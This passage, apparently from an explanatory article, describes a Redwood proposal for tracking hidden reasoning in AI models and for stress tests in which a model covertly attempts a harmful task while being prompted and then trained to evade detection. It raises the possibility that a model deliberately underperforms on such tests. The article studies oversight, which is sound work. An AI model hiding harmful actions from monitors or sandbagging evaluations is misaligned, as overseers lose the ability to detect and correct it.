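Measuring depth alone would miss some changes, such as agents starting to exchange internal states. Redwood suggests also, or instead, comparing a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability. Suppose each one-point gain in overall ability has usually come with a one-point gain on problems solved without written reasoning. A new design that gained three points without written reasoning for each point overall would deserve attention whatever its depth.

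The proposal also describes stress tests in which a model secretly attempts a harmful task while doing an ordinary one. Testers would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, much as OpenAI did with Astra, then search for more effective prompts, and finally train the model to hide what it is doing. The training matters because a model might deliberately do badly on a test that relied on instructions alone.

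Disclosure would give governments, customers and competitors a chance to object before the new design became normal, but a company could still loosen a limit, and Redwood's proposal has no penalties. Disclosure would also cover only what AI developers control. If the payments company gives its Decide call a notes file or a tool for running code, the model's published depth will stay the same, and the change to the desk will appear only in the company's own records.
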